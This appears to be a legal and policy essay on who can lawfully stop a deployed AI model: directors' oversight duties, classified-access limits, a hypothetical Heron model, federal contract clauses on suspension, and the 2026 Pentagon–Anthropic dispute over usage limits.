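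According to a Stanford Law School analysis published in March 2026, boards already face legal risk over AI systems that rewrite their own code or training, although nobody had yet brought a case. A case would be strongest if managers had told the directors that a design choice would make the system impossible to monitor, and the directors had gone ahead without demanding controls. The analysis advises company lawyers to present such risks to the board as matters of safety and legal compliance, because courts are reluctant to punish mistakes about ordinary business risk. That would get the directors' attention, but it would also give a future plaintiff better evidence, so some lawyers will be tempted to do the opposite.

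The same reasoning applies to a fault in a deployed model, but a large developer would have good defences. It has a safety framework, staff who test models and usually a board committee, so a stockholder could hardly claim that it has no reporting system. The stockholder would instead have to prove that the directors received a serious warning and consciously ignored it. If the directors discussed the warning and decided to keep the model in service, their decision would probably count as a business judgment, even if it later looked terrible. Directors would be most at risk if they postponed discussing the warning and never returned to it.

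Officers have a duty of oversight too. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers must watch for problems in their own areas and report serious ones upwards. A safety chief who hid a dangerous test result could therefore face greater legal risk than the directors who never saw it.

Legal scholars disagree about how far the doctrine should reach. Matera thinks that AI doesn't change the existing standard, and that courts should look at whether directors made a sustained effort to understand and check a system's role, without judging the technology. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Center for Ethics, argues that directors may have to monitor a risk even if no law covers it, when the company depends heavily on the technology, the risk is widespread and industry standards call for action. It cites *SolarWinds*, but the stockholders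 lost that case. Matera's view better fits how courts have ruled so far.

*Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) finds that an oversight lawsuit now follows almost every corporate fiasco, and that most of these suits depend on what a court can infer about the directors' state of mind. Yehonatan Shiman, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026, thinks the Caremark doctrine has become "oversized". He notes that perhaps the first trial of such a claim involving a public company's director began in July 2025. Meta's stockholders were seeking $8 billion, and the parties settled on the second day.

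*Splitting Caremark* (2026) proposes dividing the doctrine into two duties. Directors would have a duty to monitor business and operational risks, though the company's certificate could excuse them from damages for breaching it. They would also have a duty to keep the company in compliance with laws that carry penalties, even laws that matter little to the business. If courts adopted this, directors might face less risk of liability than they do now for neglecting a dangerous but lawful fault in a model, but they would face more for neglecting a law such as California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to report serious safety incidents.

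Even a successful stockholder claim would do little to get a model shut down. Stockholders normally sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company rather than to the people the model harmed. They must also show why the board can't fairly decide whether to sue, and the case may take years. The threat of a lawsuit can make directors read a safety report more carefully, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants a decision the same day.

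### What uncleared directors cannot find out

All these rules depend on what the directors know, and in classified work they may know very little. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which sets the government's security rules for contractors (32 CFR part 117), requires a person to have a favourable security decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the particular information before seeing it. A board seat doesn't meet any of these conditions, and a clearance alone doesn't entitle a director to every classified file.

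*Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a company that needs such access to have three cleared officials: a senior manager responsible for the operation, a security officer and an official who watches for insider threats. The senior manager must stay fully informed about the company's classified operations, and so may know about a dangerous use of the model but have no lawful way to describe it to the board.

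The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures* also requires the company to list anyone else with authority to influence its management or its classified work, which will often include directors. The agency that supervises the company's security can require those people to obtain clearances or let the company exclude them from classified information. For defence work, that agency is normally the Defense Department, which is also the customer, so it has a large say in which directors may learn how it uses the model. The government has a legitimate reason for this, since directors of a large company may have foreign business ties and each additional person with access could leak information.

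To exclude a director, the board must pass a formal resolution affirming that the director's position doesn't enable them to harm the company's performance of its classified contracts. This seems inconsistent with the director's power to vote to withdraw the model. The regulation doesn't take away the director's vote under Delaware law, but a government lawyer could cite the resolution if an excluded director cast the deciding vote to end classified service.

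A change of leadership can make this worse, because a new senior manager may have to work without access to classified information until a clearance comes through, while a cleared employee handles the security duties. If a board replaced a chief executive who held that role as quickly as OpenAI's board did in 2023, the new chief executive might have the authority to order a shutdown but be unable to read the reason for it.

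Boards can work around some of this secrecy by putting cleared directors on a committee for classified work and by asking cleared staff questions with unclassified answers, such as whether the customer has reported any serious errors. These steps help little with an isolated deployment, where the developer's own staff may not know what the customer is doing. Secrecy also protects directors from lawsuits, because they can't consciously ignore a warning they never received, and stockholders will struggle to obtain classified warnings.

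### Larkfield's board decides

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical company with the faulty model Heron, has a $200 million agreement with a defence department for the coming year. Larkfield's cleared staff run Heron on a classified cloud and can cut it off. Providing the service will cost $80 million, so Larkfield would lose $120 million in profit by ending it, plus any contract penalty.

The researchers think the fault has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster during the year. The disaster would cost $100 billion, of which Larkfield would bear $10 billion in damages and lost business. The department replies that it would have no replacement for three months. It estimates a 0.2 per cent chance that its analysts would miss something during that gap, leading to an equally costly disaster.

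The point at which stopping becomes the better choice depends on which losses the directors count.

| Rule | Losses counted | Stop if the chance of disaster exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Larkfield's own profit and its share of the disaster | 1.2% |
| Public benefit corporation, weighing every dollar equally | Larkfield's profit and everyone's losses from either disaster | 0.32% |
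| OpenAI's safety undertaking | Everyone's losses from either disaster | 0.2% |

If Larkfield is an ordinary corporation, its expected loss from the fault is 0.5 per cent of $10 billion, or $50 million. That is less than the $120 million profit, so a narrow financial calculation favours keeping Heron. The directors may still stop it. The researchers' estimate could easily be too low by a factor of three, which would reverse the result, and other customers might leave if they heard about the fault. A court would examine whether the directors had read the research and whether any of them had a personal interest, such as a stake in a firm that profits from the agreement, but it would not redo the calculation.

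As a public benefit corporation, Larkfield can count everybody's losses. Keeping Heron has an expected harm of $500 million. Stopping it costs $320 million, made up of $200 million in expected harm during the gap and $120 million in lost profit. Stopping looks better if every dollar counts equally, but the directors don't have to weigh harm and profit equally. If they gave each dollar of profit three times the weight of a dollar of harm, the cost of stopping would rise to $560 million and they would keep Heron. Section 365(b) would probably protect them.

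Under **OpenAI's safety undertaking**, directors cannot count the profit, because the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) excludes every interest other than the mission, including stockholders' financial interests. The $500 million of expected harm then exceeds the remaining $200 million, so the directors should shut Heron down. The undertaking leads to a different decision from equal weighting only when the chance of disaster is between 0.2 and 0.32 per cent. Its more important effect is to stop directors from giving profit extra weight.

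Directors can still consider the department's argument about its analysts under this rule, because OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity and a missed attack would harm people too. A director could also argue that they should consider revenue because the mission needs it. That argument is weak, though not hopeless, because the rule bans considering any other interest.

Someone also has to decide that Heron is a safety and security issue. Not For Private Gain's *November Update*, written by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, interprets that term to include everything the safety committee decides. On that reading, the committee might bring Heron under the rule just by taking up the matter. The memorandum also promises the committee a contract with "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. That right would help the committee block a renewal of the agreement,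 but it is less clear that leaving a model running is an action that needs approval.

If OpenAI's directors broke the undertaking, Delaware's attorney general could act for the public. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes her as representing the non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She has no such role at Anthropic, which has no non-profit parent. Critics doubt that OpenAI's arrangement will work in practice. Weissman, for example, called the non-profit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business.

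Now suppose the fault appears only when Heron analyses radar data, and whether the department uses it for radar is classified. Two of Larkfield's seven directors have the clearances to find out. If the department doesn't use Heron for radar, the risk is close to zero and the company can keep its $200 million. If it does, the risk is several times the researchers' estimate. The two directors can vote accordingly but can't tell the other five why. The board could make the two a committee and ask for a one-line recommendation, which section 141(e) would let the other five rely on in good faith.

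## 2025: the first large government contracts and the vendor's right to suspend service

Larkfield's directors left the contract penalty out of their calculation. To estimate it, they would have to know what kind of agreement the company had signed and with whom. Four real developers had reason to ask the same questions in the summer of 2025, when federal agencies began to buy frontier models on a large scale.

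### The Pentagon's four agreements

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies would help the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office develop AI agents for combat, intelligence and office work, according to the office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025). Breaking Defense (2025) described this as a step beyond the text and chat tools that a Pentagon task force had spent almost 18 months studying.

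A ceiling is the most the government may spend, and it can spend less. OpenAI's award, whose details the Pentagon had published a month earlier, had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon committed just under $2 million of that at signing. OpenAI had no claim to the rest unless the Pentagon chose to spend it.

*Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) describes two-year contracts to develop prototypes. Anthropic's announcement and the Pentagon's notice for OpenAI both used a more exact term, "other transaction agreement", which is a federal agreement, often for prototypes, that is exempt from most standard procurement rules. These agreements may therefore lack the rules on stopping work that bind an ordinary contractor.

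The Pentagon could also get the same models through an Army workspace run by a company called Ask Sage and through two data platforms with built-in models, Advana and the Maven Smart System, according to its announcement. Claude reached classified networks through Palantir, and in February 2026 it was still the only one of the four companies' models there, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. Anthropic's $200 million agreement was separate from its supply through Palantir, so ending one would not automatically end the other.

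### Civilian agencies pay a dollar or less

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for other agencies. In August 2025 it added Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to its schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that any agency can order from. OpenAI then offered ChatGPT to each agency for $1 for a year. Anthropic matched the price and extended the offer to Congress and the courts, Google asked for 47 cents, and in September xAI asked for 42 cents. *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (Axios, 2025) reported that when xAI announced its Pentagon award in July, it also said the government could buy its products.

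The developers were clearly charging low prices to win users. But a cheap order under the schedule carries the same legal terms as an expensive one, including a GSA clause that restricts a supplier's right to suspend service.

An official who buys a chatbot subscription with a government purchase card may get much less protection. The Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 12 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2025), which contains the rewritten rules for commercial purchases, requires no written contract clauses for very small purchases. The developer's ordinary terms of service then govern most questions about suspension.

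### Why it matters who signed

A developer that stops serving an agency may be breaking a promise to the government, to another company, or to nobody.

| Route | Who owes the service to the government | Whom the developer answers to if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon prototype agreement | Developer | The Pentagon, on terms the two negotiated |
| GSA schedule | Developer or a reseller | The agency or the reseller |
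| Palantir's software | Palantir | Palantir |
| Commercial cloud | Cloud firm or a reseller | The cloud firm |

Suppose Larkfield licenses Heron to a prime contractor, which supplies it to the army. Under the termination rules in *FAR Overhaul*, Larkfield has no direct contract rights against the government if the army ends the prime contract. It can seek payment only from the prime contractor. The army normally can't declare Larkfield in default either, because Larkfield never promised it anything. If Larkfield withdraws Heron, the army will complain to the prime contractor, which will complain to Larkfield.

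Under the default clause in many fixed-price government contracts, a subcontractor's failure excuses the prime contractor only if the cause was beyond the control of both firms. A decision by Larkfield's chief executive is within Larkfield's control, so it doesn't excuse the prime contractor. A careful prime contractor will therefore ask for a promise of continued supply or keep a second model ready.

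Government demands also reach the developer through prime contractors. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, points out that a prime contractor must certify that it meets federal requirements and risks a fraud claim if a supplier's failure makes the certification false. The contractor therefore has good reason to write those requirements into its contracts with developers. A developer may end up with most of the duties of a government contract without ever signing one or gaining any of the rights it would provide.

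### How the government can stop

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for federal purchasing. The FAR Council, a group of four federal bodies, began rewriting it in 2025, and virtually all agencies have adopted the interim text, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The council proposed permanent rules in June and September 2026, with a last group still to come (Wiley, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*, 2026). Wiley found no date for the final rules in the September proposals. The clause numbers below may change because the council is considering new ones throughout the FAR.

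**Termination for convenience** is the government's right to end a contract even if the contractor is not at fault. Under paragraph (l) of FAR 52.212-4, the standard clause for commercial purchases, the contractor must immediately stop all work and make its suppliers and subcontractors stop. This is about as close as the standard terms come to a shutdown order. If an agency terminated Larkfield's contract, Larkfield would have to tell its cloud host to stop serving that agency, but both could keep serving other customers.

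The contractor receives a share of the price for the work it has done, plus reasonable costs caused by the termination, but no profit on the unfinished work. It can challenge the decision, but courts rarely overturn a termination unless the official acted in bad faith or abused their discretion.

The government can use **termination for cause** when a contractor defaults or breaks any term of the contract. Unless the failure is late delivery, the contracting officer must first send a cure notice, which gives the contractor a chance to fix the problem. After termination, the government owes nothing for services it hasn't accepted and can claim damages. If the officer was wrong to terminate for cause, the law treats the termination as one for convenience, so the mistake usually costs the government no more than a lawful termination for convenience would have.

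Paragraph (m) also lets the government terminate for cause if a contractor fails to give "adequate assurances of future performance" when asked. If a chief executive said publicly that she might withdraw a model on safety grounds, the government could request such assurances, and she would have to promise not to withdraw the model or risk losing the contract.

A **stop-work order** suits an investigation better. Under the usual clause, FAR 52.242-15, a contracting officer can halt all or part of the work for up to 90 days, or longer if the contractor agrees. The contractor must obey at once and keep its costs down. Before the period ends, the officer must cancel the order or terminate the work. If work resumes, the contractor can ask for more time and for payment of any extra costs the pause caused.

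The Department of Energy text does not list this clause for commercial purchases, and an agency needs formal permission to add unlisted clauses. An officer who wants a 30-day pause in a commercial contract may therefore need the vendor's consent. The agency can still stop using the model, but it may have to keep paying.

### The vendor's duty to keep performing

A vendor has no matching right to end the contract for its own convenience, and it normally has to keep working during a dispute with its customer. FAR 52.233-1, the disputes clause, requires a contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" until the dispute is finally resolved and to comply with the contracting officer's decisions in the meantime. Paragraph (e) of FAR 52.212-4 repeats the duty for commercial purchases. Trope notes in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that private customers seldom demand this of their suppliers.

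Larkfield can submit a claim to the contracting officer if it thinks a benefits agency is violating Heron's usage policy. If the officer rejects the claim, Larkfield can appeal to a board or a court, which may take a year or more. Larkfield has to keep Heron running for the agency until the appeal is over. If Larkfield wins, it may receive money for the use it wanted to prevent.

This rule is reasonable because an agency can't run a benefits system or a radar network if each supplier may switch off its part during a contract dispute, and a supplier could threaten a shutdown to get a higher price. The rule works less well when the supplier objects that continuing is dangerous, because money paid two years later doesn't undo the harm.

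Vendors might be able to avoid the duty to continue because it covers disputes "arising under the contract". Government lawyers have traditionally used that phrase for disputes that a clause of the contract can settle, and have treated other claims, including many claims for breach, as merely related to the contract. Larkfield could argue that the agency's forbidden use was a breach of the second kind, and serious enough to release Larkfield from its own duties. This would be a big risk, because if a court later disagreed, Larkfield would have been in default from the day it stopped service. Agencies can also choose a version of the disputes clause that covers both categories.

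The General Services Administration (GSA) has an additional clause that largely removes this argument for orders under its schedule. Paragraph (w)(1)(iv) of the clause, *Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Products and Commercial Services*, forbids a supplier to "unilaterally revoke, terminate or suspend" the government's rights "except as allowed by this contract". A supplier that believes the agency has broken the licence must bring a claim and continue to perform. The clause was in GSA's manual in June 2026, but it still cited paragraph (d) for disputes, which is paragraph (e) in the rewritten FAR.

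The clause also prevents a vendor from giving itself new rights after signing. Many software companies change their terms of service by posting a new version, but GSA's clause allows this only for minor changes. Both sides must agree to any change that reduces the level of service or alters the government's rights. If Larkfield tightened its public usage policy in March, the new version would not bind an agency that had ordered Heron in January.

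An earlier draft of the clause would have given a developer with a dangerous model more freedom to suspend service. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Commercial Supplier Agreements Coalition Comments* (2015) contains a marked-up version that banned suspension "unless generally withdrawn from the commercial market". A developer that withdrew a model from everyone would have met that condition. The current clause omits those words, so withdrawing Heron from the public gives Larkfield no automatic right to withdraw it from an agency.

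The safest way for a vendor to leave is to finish the contract and not sign another. Google did this after more than 3,000 employees protested against Project Maven, under which the company used machine learning to identify objects in military drone footage. Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel. Google went on to win other defence and intelligence business. This approach suited an ethical objection that could wait until the contract ended, but it would not help with a newly discovered fault that needed immediate action.

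### Writing a right to stop into the contract

A developer can try to negotiate better terms before it signs. The Department of Energy text lets agencies adapt most of FAR 52.212-4 to normal commercial practice. They can change the paragraphs on termination and excusable delay, but not the disputes paragraph, which implements a statute.

The contract's order of precedence decides which term applies when two conflict. The description of the service ranks first, the disputes paragraph second, a vendor's licence attached as an addendum fourth, and the paragraphs on termination and excusable delay sixth. A licence that permits emergency shutdowns could therefore override the standard rule on delay, but not the duty to continue during a dispute. In a notice on GovInfo, the government's document archive, the Environmental Protection Agency complained that this order might let suppliers' terms override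 federal ones. The General Services Administration (2018) reduced that risk for its own contracts by confirming that its list of unenforceable supplier terms takes precedence over a supplier's licence.

Larkfield's best option is probably to include the right to suspend Heron in the contract's description of the service. The contract could define the service as access to Heron except while Larkfield has suspended it for a serious safety fault, and require Larkfield to supply Heron 2 in the meantime. A suspension would then be part of the service the agency bought, and would be "allowed by this contract" under GSA's clause. This is also the easiest way to follow O'Brien and colleagues' advice to reserve a right to restrict or stop a model. The agency may refuse, or demand that its own officials confirm the fault first.

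### Whether a safety shutdown counts as an excuse

Without such a term, a vendor that suspends service has to show that its failure to perform was excusable. Paragraph (f) of FAR 52.212-4 excuses a contractor if the cause was beyond its reasonable control and it was not at fault or negligent. Examples include fires, floods, epidemics, strikes and acts of the government "in either its sovereign or contractual capacity". The contractor must tell the contracting officer quickly, fix the problem as soon as it can, and report when the problem is over.

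A binding government order fits this description well. If the Commerce Department forbids Larkfield to supply Heron, Larkfield can cite that order to the benefits agency as its excuse, even though a different part of the government issued it. The excuse protects Larkfield from a finding of default but does not normally entitle it to payment for service it didn't provide.

The order may also excuse only part of the shutdown. Suppose it bars only foreign nationals from using Heron, and Larkfield withdraws the model from everyone because it can't tell who is foreign, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The agency's American staff would then lose a service that the order did not forbid. Larkfield would have to show that it had no reasonable way to keep serving them, and the agency's lawyers would ask why a company that sells to governments had never checked its users' nationality.

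A voluntary safety shutdown is much harder to excuse, because the company chose it. Larkfield's best argument is that the fault in the model, rather than the decision to shut it down, caused the failure to perform, and that no competent developer could have found the fault earlier. The agency can reply that Larkfield designed, trained and tested the model, so the model's faults are within the company's control. Larkfield would have a stronger case if outsiders had caused the danger, for example by stealing the credentials that protect the model.

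Larkfield could also rely on the warranty in the same clause, in which a contractor promises that what it supplies is fit for its purpose. Larkfield might argue that supplying a model it knows to be dangerous would break that promise. The agency's remedies for a defective service include having the contractor redo it or paying a lower price, so Larkfield could offer Heron 2 as a correction instead of announcing a shutdown. This is a sensible way to begin talks with the agency, but it fails if the agency bought Heron because Heron 2 couldn't do the job.

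The standard terms give a vendor an incentive to leave a faulty model running. Paragraph (p) generally protects the vendor from liability for the wider consequences of defects in services the government has accepted. If Larkfield leaves Heron running and the fault causes a disaster, it may owe the agency little under the contract, provided it hasn't lied about what it knew, whereas if it turns Heron off and nothing happens, it may have to pay for a replacement. People outside the contract could still sue over a disaster, and the company's reputation would suffer.

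Much of this trouble disappears if the contracting officer agrees to the shutdown, because the two sides can change the contract in writing at any time and an agreed pause isn't a default. An officer who sees convincing test results will often prefer a pause to an unsafe tool. In an emergency, Larkfield's lawyer should probably call the contracting officer while the engineers are still confirming the fault.

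### Other transaction agreements

None of these standard clauses applies automatically to an other transaction agreement. The parties can copy, change or leave out the FAR's termination, stop-work, disputes and delay terms. GSA's suspension clause is for GSA's contracts and would be unusual in a Pentagon prototype agreement. The statute behind the FAR's disputes process covers procurement contracts, and lawyers disagree about how far it extends beyond them, so the agreement usually sets out its own dispute process.

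Some of these agreements let the company end the work early. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has used a model agreement that lets either side do so after consulting the other, if it reasonably decides that the results won't justify the cost. A developer with a similar term would be in a far stronger position than an ordinary contractor. But the Pentagon can also negotiate a term that forbids any suspension, and a company that wants a $200 million award may accept it. One has to read the particular agreement to know whether the company can suspend service.

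If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon may follow it with a production contract under the FAR, without a new competition. A developer that was free to suspend its prototype in 2025 might then have to keep the same model running in 2027.

### What it costs to stop

Suppose the benefits agency has a fixed-price contract for Heron with $5 million of service remaining. Larkfield withdraws the model without an excuse. The agency terminates for cause and buys a similar service from a rival for $7 million. It no longer owes Larkfield the $5 million, so it claims the $2 million difference from Larkfield.

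If the remaining service would have cost Larkfield $2 million to provide, the outcomes compare as follows.

| Who stops, and why | Larkfield's lost profit | Replacement claim | Larkfield's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, for convenience | $3 million | None | $3 million |
| Larkfield, under a binding government order | $3 million | None | $3 million |
| Larkfield, without an excuse | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |

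The agency needs $7 million for a replacement in all three cases, but it can recover part of the money only in the last one.

*FAR Overhaul* requires the officer to buy a similar replacement at a reasonable price, with as much competition as possible. If the agency buys 50% more than it needs to replace Heron, for a total of $10.5 million, it can charge Larkfield only the extra cost of replacing Heron, which is still $2 million. These detailed rules are only guidance for commercial contracts, where the government relies on its general right to damages, but a court would probably calculate the damages the same way. Contracts that reimburse a contractor's costs don't provide for recovering the extra price of a replacement.

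If an agency paid $1 for a year of ChatGPT, and OpenAI then withdrew it, the agency could try to claim almost the whole price of a replacement as extra cost. For an equivalent service priced at $7 million, the claim would be for nearly $7 million. But while rivals were offering their models for 47 and 42 cents, the agency would have struggled to show any loss.

A $2 million claim would be small for a large developer. Anthropic earned that much in about 15 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Replacing a model on a classified network could cost far more, since a senior official admitted to Axios that rivals were "just behind" Claude in specialised government uses. Even so, most developers would worry more about losing future government business than about paying damages.

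Contracting officers record each contractor's performance at least once a year, and other officials read those records before they award new work. If a company's failure to perform is serious and deliberate, an agency can debar it from federal contracts generally, usually for up to three years. According to Tillipman, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with firms that show a pattern of conduct at odds with the memorandum's AI policies. That includes contracts in which the firm is only a subcontractor, so supplying a model through Palantir or a cloud firm would not protect a developer.

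Exclusion isn't certain, however. In 1991 the Pentagon terminated for default its contract with General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas for the A-12, a navy stealth aircraft. Trope observes that the Pentagon usually keeps considering bids from large contractors after such a failure. A developer with one of the few models that can do a job may get the same treatment, but a small supplier with several competitors probably won't.

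The government can't easily use these contract terms to make a developer switch a model back on, since its usual remedy is money. To compel the service, it would need another power, such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the President require firms to accept and prioritise orders for national defence.

### Starlink near Crimea

Two suppliers had already limited a military customer's use of their technology, in both cases under arrangements outside the FAR. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, began providing Ukraine with its satellite internet service, Starlink, in the first days of the Russian invasion in February 2022. That September, Ukraine sent drone boats packed with explosives towards the Russian fleet in occupied Crimea. The boats lost their connection and washed ashore.

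Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. Musk later added that American sanctions on Crimea barred him from providing the service without the government's permission.

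The two accounts would lead to different results under an American contract. A supplier that turns off a working service during an operation has suspended it, but one that declines to extend the service to a new area may not have broken any promise, and it also has a legal excuse if sanctions forbid the extension. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered an actual shutdown in September 2022, over parts of southern Ukraine that the army was trying to retake. SpaceX called that report inaccurate.

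Part of the Starlink service in Ukraine was donated at the time, and the Pentagon did not confirm a contract for it until June 2023. After the Crimea story came out, Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary, said the military would need assurances that commercial services would be available when it relied on them in operations. Officials remembered the episode when they bought AI models. It is probably the best argument for requiring vendors to continue service, because one executive had decided during a war where an allied army could communicate.

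### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company began a review and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It did not disable other services, including its cybersecurity work for Israel.

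Because the unit was using hosted access, Microsoft could cut it off without the ministry's help. But Microsoft had trouble finding out what its customer was doing because it had promised not to look at customers' content. It relied instead on its own business records and on the journalists' reporting, without which it might never have investigated. The records supported parts of the reporting, such as the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands.

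Under GSA's clause, an American agency in the same position could have told Microsoft to bring a claim and keep the service running. According to the Guardian's sources, the Israeli unit instead moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, about seven weeks before Microsoft announced that it had cut off the services.

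## January to March 2026: the Pentagon's demand for any lawful use

The Pentagon wanted AI developers to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use", which would let the government use a model for any legal purpose, even one the developer's usage policy prohibited. Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits. By March 2026 the government had told its agencies to stop using Claude, but had also told Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

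### Two limits that Anthropic kept

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction for the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors. Anthropic's policy for defence customers was already looser than its public one, and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The company agreed to give up most of the remaining restrictions, but not its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision.

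Dario Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Amodei argued mainly that Claude wasn't reliable enough. He thought it couldn't yet be trusted with lethal decisions, given the harm a mistake might do, and that in surveillance it might gather more about Americans than its user intended. He also thought existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with such data. That last point is about policy more than engineering, and the Pentagon could fairly reply that Congress should decide whether the law is out of date.

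On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, extended the demand with a memorandum requiring an any-lawful-use term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. This presumably left Michael little room to make an exception for one company. Six days later Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of his proposed limits. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he wasn't second-guessing how the Pentagon runs its operations. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

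### The disputed telephone call

Michael later accused Anthropic of wanting a role in approving operations. In a declaration of 24 March, after Anthropic sued, he said Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Amodei had said publicly in February that the company had never objected to a particular military operation or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case.

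The two accounts may describe the same offer. Anthropic would have seen a call as a way to relax a ban in an emergency, while a commander with minutes to respond to an attack would have seen that he couldn't use his own software until the company answered the phone.

An argument about the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, made the dispute worse. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked someone at Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid, and had implied disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners except on technical matters. In the lawsuit, Michael made a similar complaint about an operation he did not name, but he identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use of Claude. Neither side disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to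 that use.

### A veto or a product limit

The official who spoke to Axios said that Anthropic's two categories had large grey areas, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. This complaint has a serious principle behind it, because voters can remove a president who misuses the military, and Congress and the courts can restrain him, but none of them chose Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

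Anthropic replied that it wasn't trying to command anyone. A manufacturer can refuse to sell its product for use in conditions where it knows the product fails, and a buyer who disagrees can go elsewhere. Amodei's offer to help with a handover supports this reading, because a company that wanted leverage over operations would be unlikely to help make itself replaceable. But the Pentagon couldn't easily switch, because Claude was still the only one of the four companies' models on classified networks.

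The Pentagon's objection is strongest against a supplier that can interfere during an operation. Anthropic had written down its limits in advance and had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems. It could complain of a breach or refuse to supply the next model. That still gave it some influence, because a cautious contractor such as Palantir might hesitate to help with a use close to one of the limits.

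### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said his other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude.

If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which is a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts. He would also bar the company from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

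Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies "like the Department of War" that were already using it. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic was unhelpful during that period.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. This went much further than ending the Pentagon's own purchases. Amazon sells cloud services to the military and also rents Claude to businesses, so if Hegseth had enforced his words literally, Amazon would have had to choose between the two. The Pentagon might then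 have cut off a bank or hospital with no government ties from Claude without shutting down any servers itself.

The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower. It excluded Anthropic from supplying products or services, directly or as a subcontractor, for purchases involving national security systems. Negotiations continued, and on the morning of 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close here". They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. The court suspended the government's measures on 26 March and held most of them unlawful in August.

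### How agencies switched Claude off

Records in the case show that many civilian agencies already using Claude cut it off within days of Trump's post, before the formal designation. They did so even though the post arguably gave them six months to stop using it.

| Agency | Date in 2026 | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration | 27 February | Suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, an AI service for federal agencies |
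| Office of Personnel Management | 27 February | Blocked access to Claude |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 28 February | Refused a request to authorise a Claude model |
| Treasury | 2 March | Announced that it was ending all use; the models were gone by the end of the week |
| Veterans Affairs | 3 March | Suspended access until further guidance |
| Commerce | Early March | Several offices removed Anthropic's products |

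The agencies used controls they already had. One took the models off a shared service, others blocked them on their own networks, and the Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to remove Claude from an internal website. None of this required Anthropic's cooperation, and the public kept using Claude. A president can therefore end most government use of a hosted model within a weekend, at least if no judge has intervened.

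Dealing with the work that depended on Claude took longer. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was disabling Claude and then, on 2 March, told employees to identify what relied on it and what could replace it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, sent Anthropic stop-work orders and told its teams to pause projects that used the company's AI. State Department officials gave instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. One of Anthropic's commercial partners switched to a rival's model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration.

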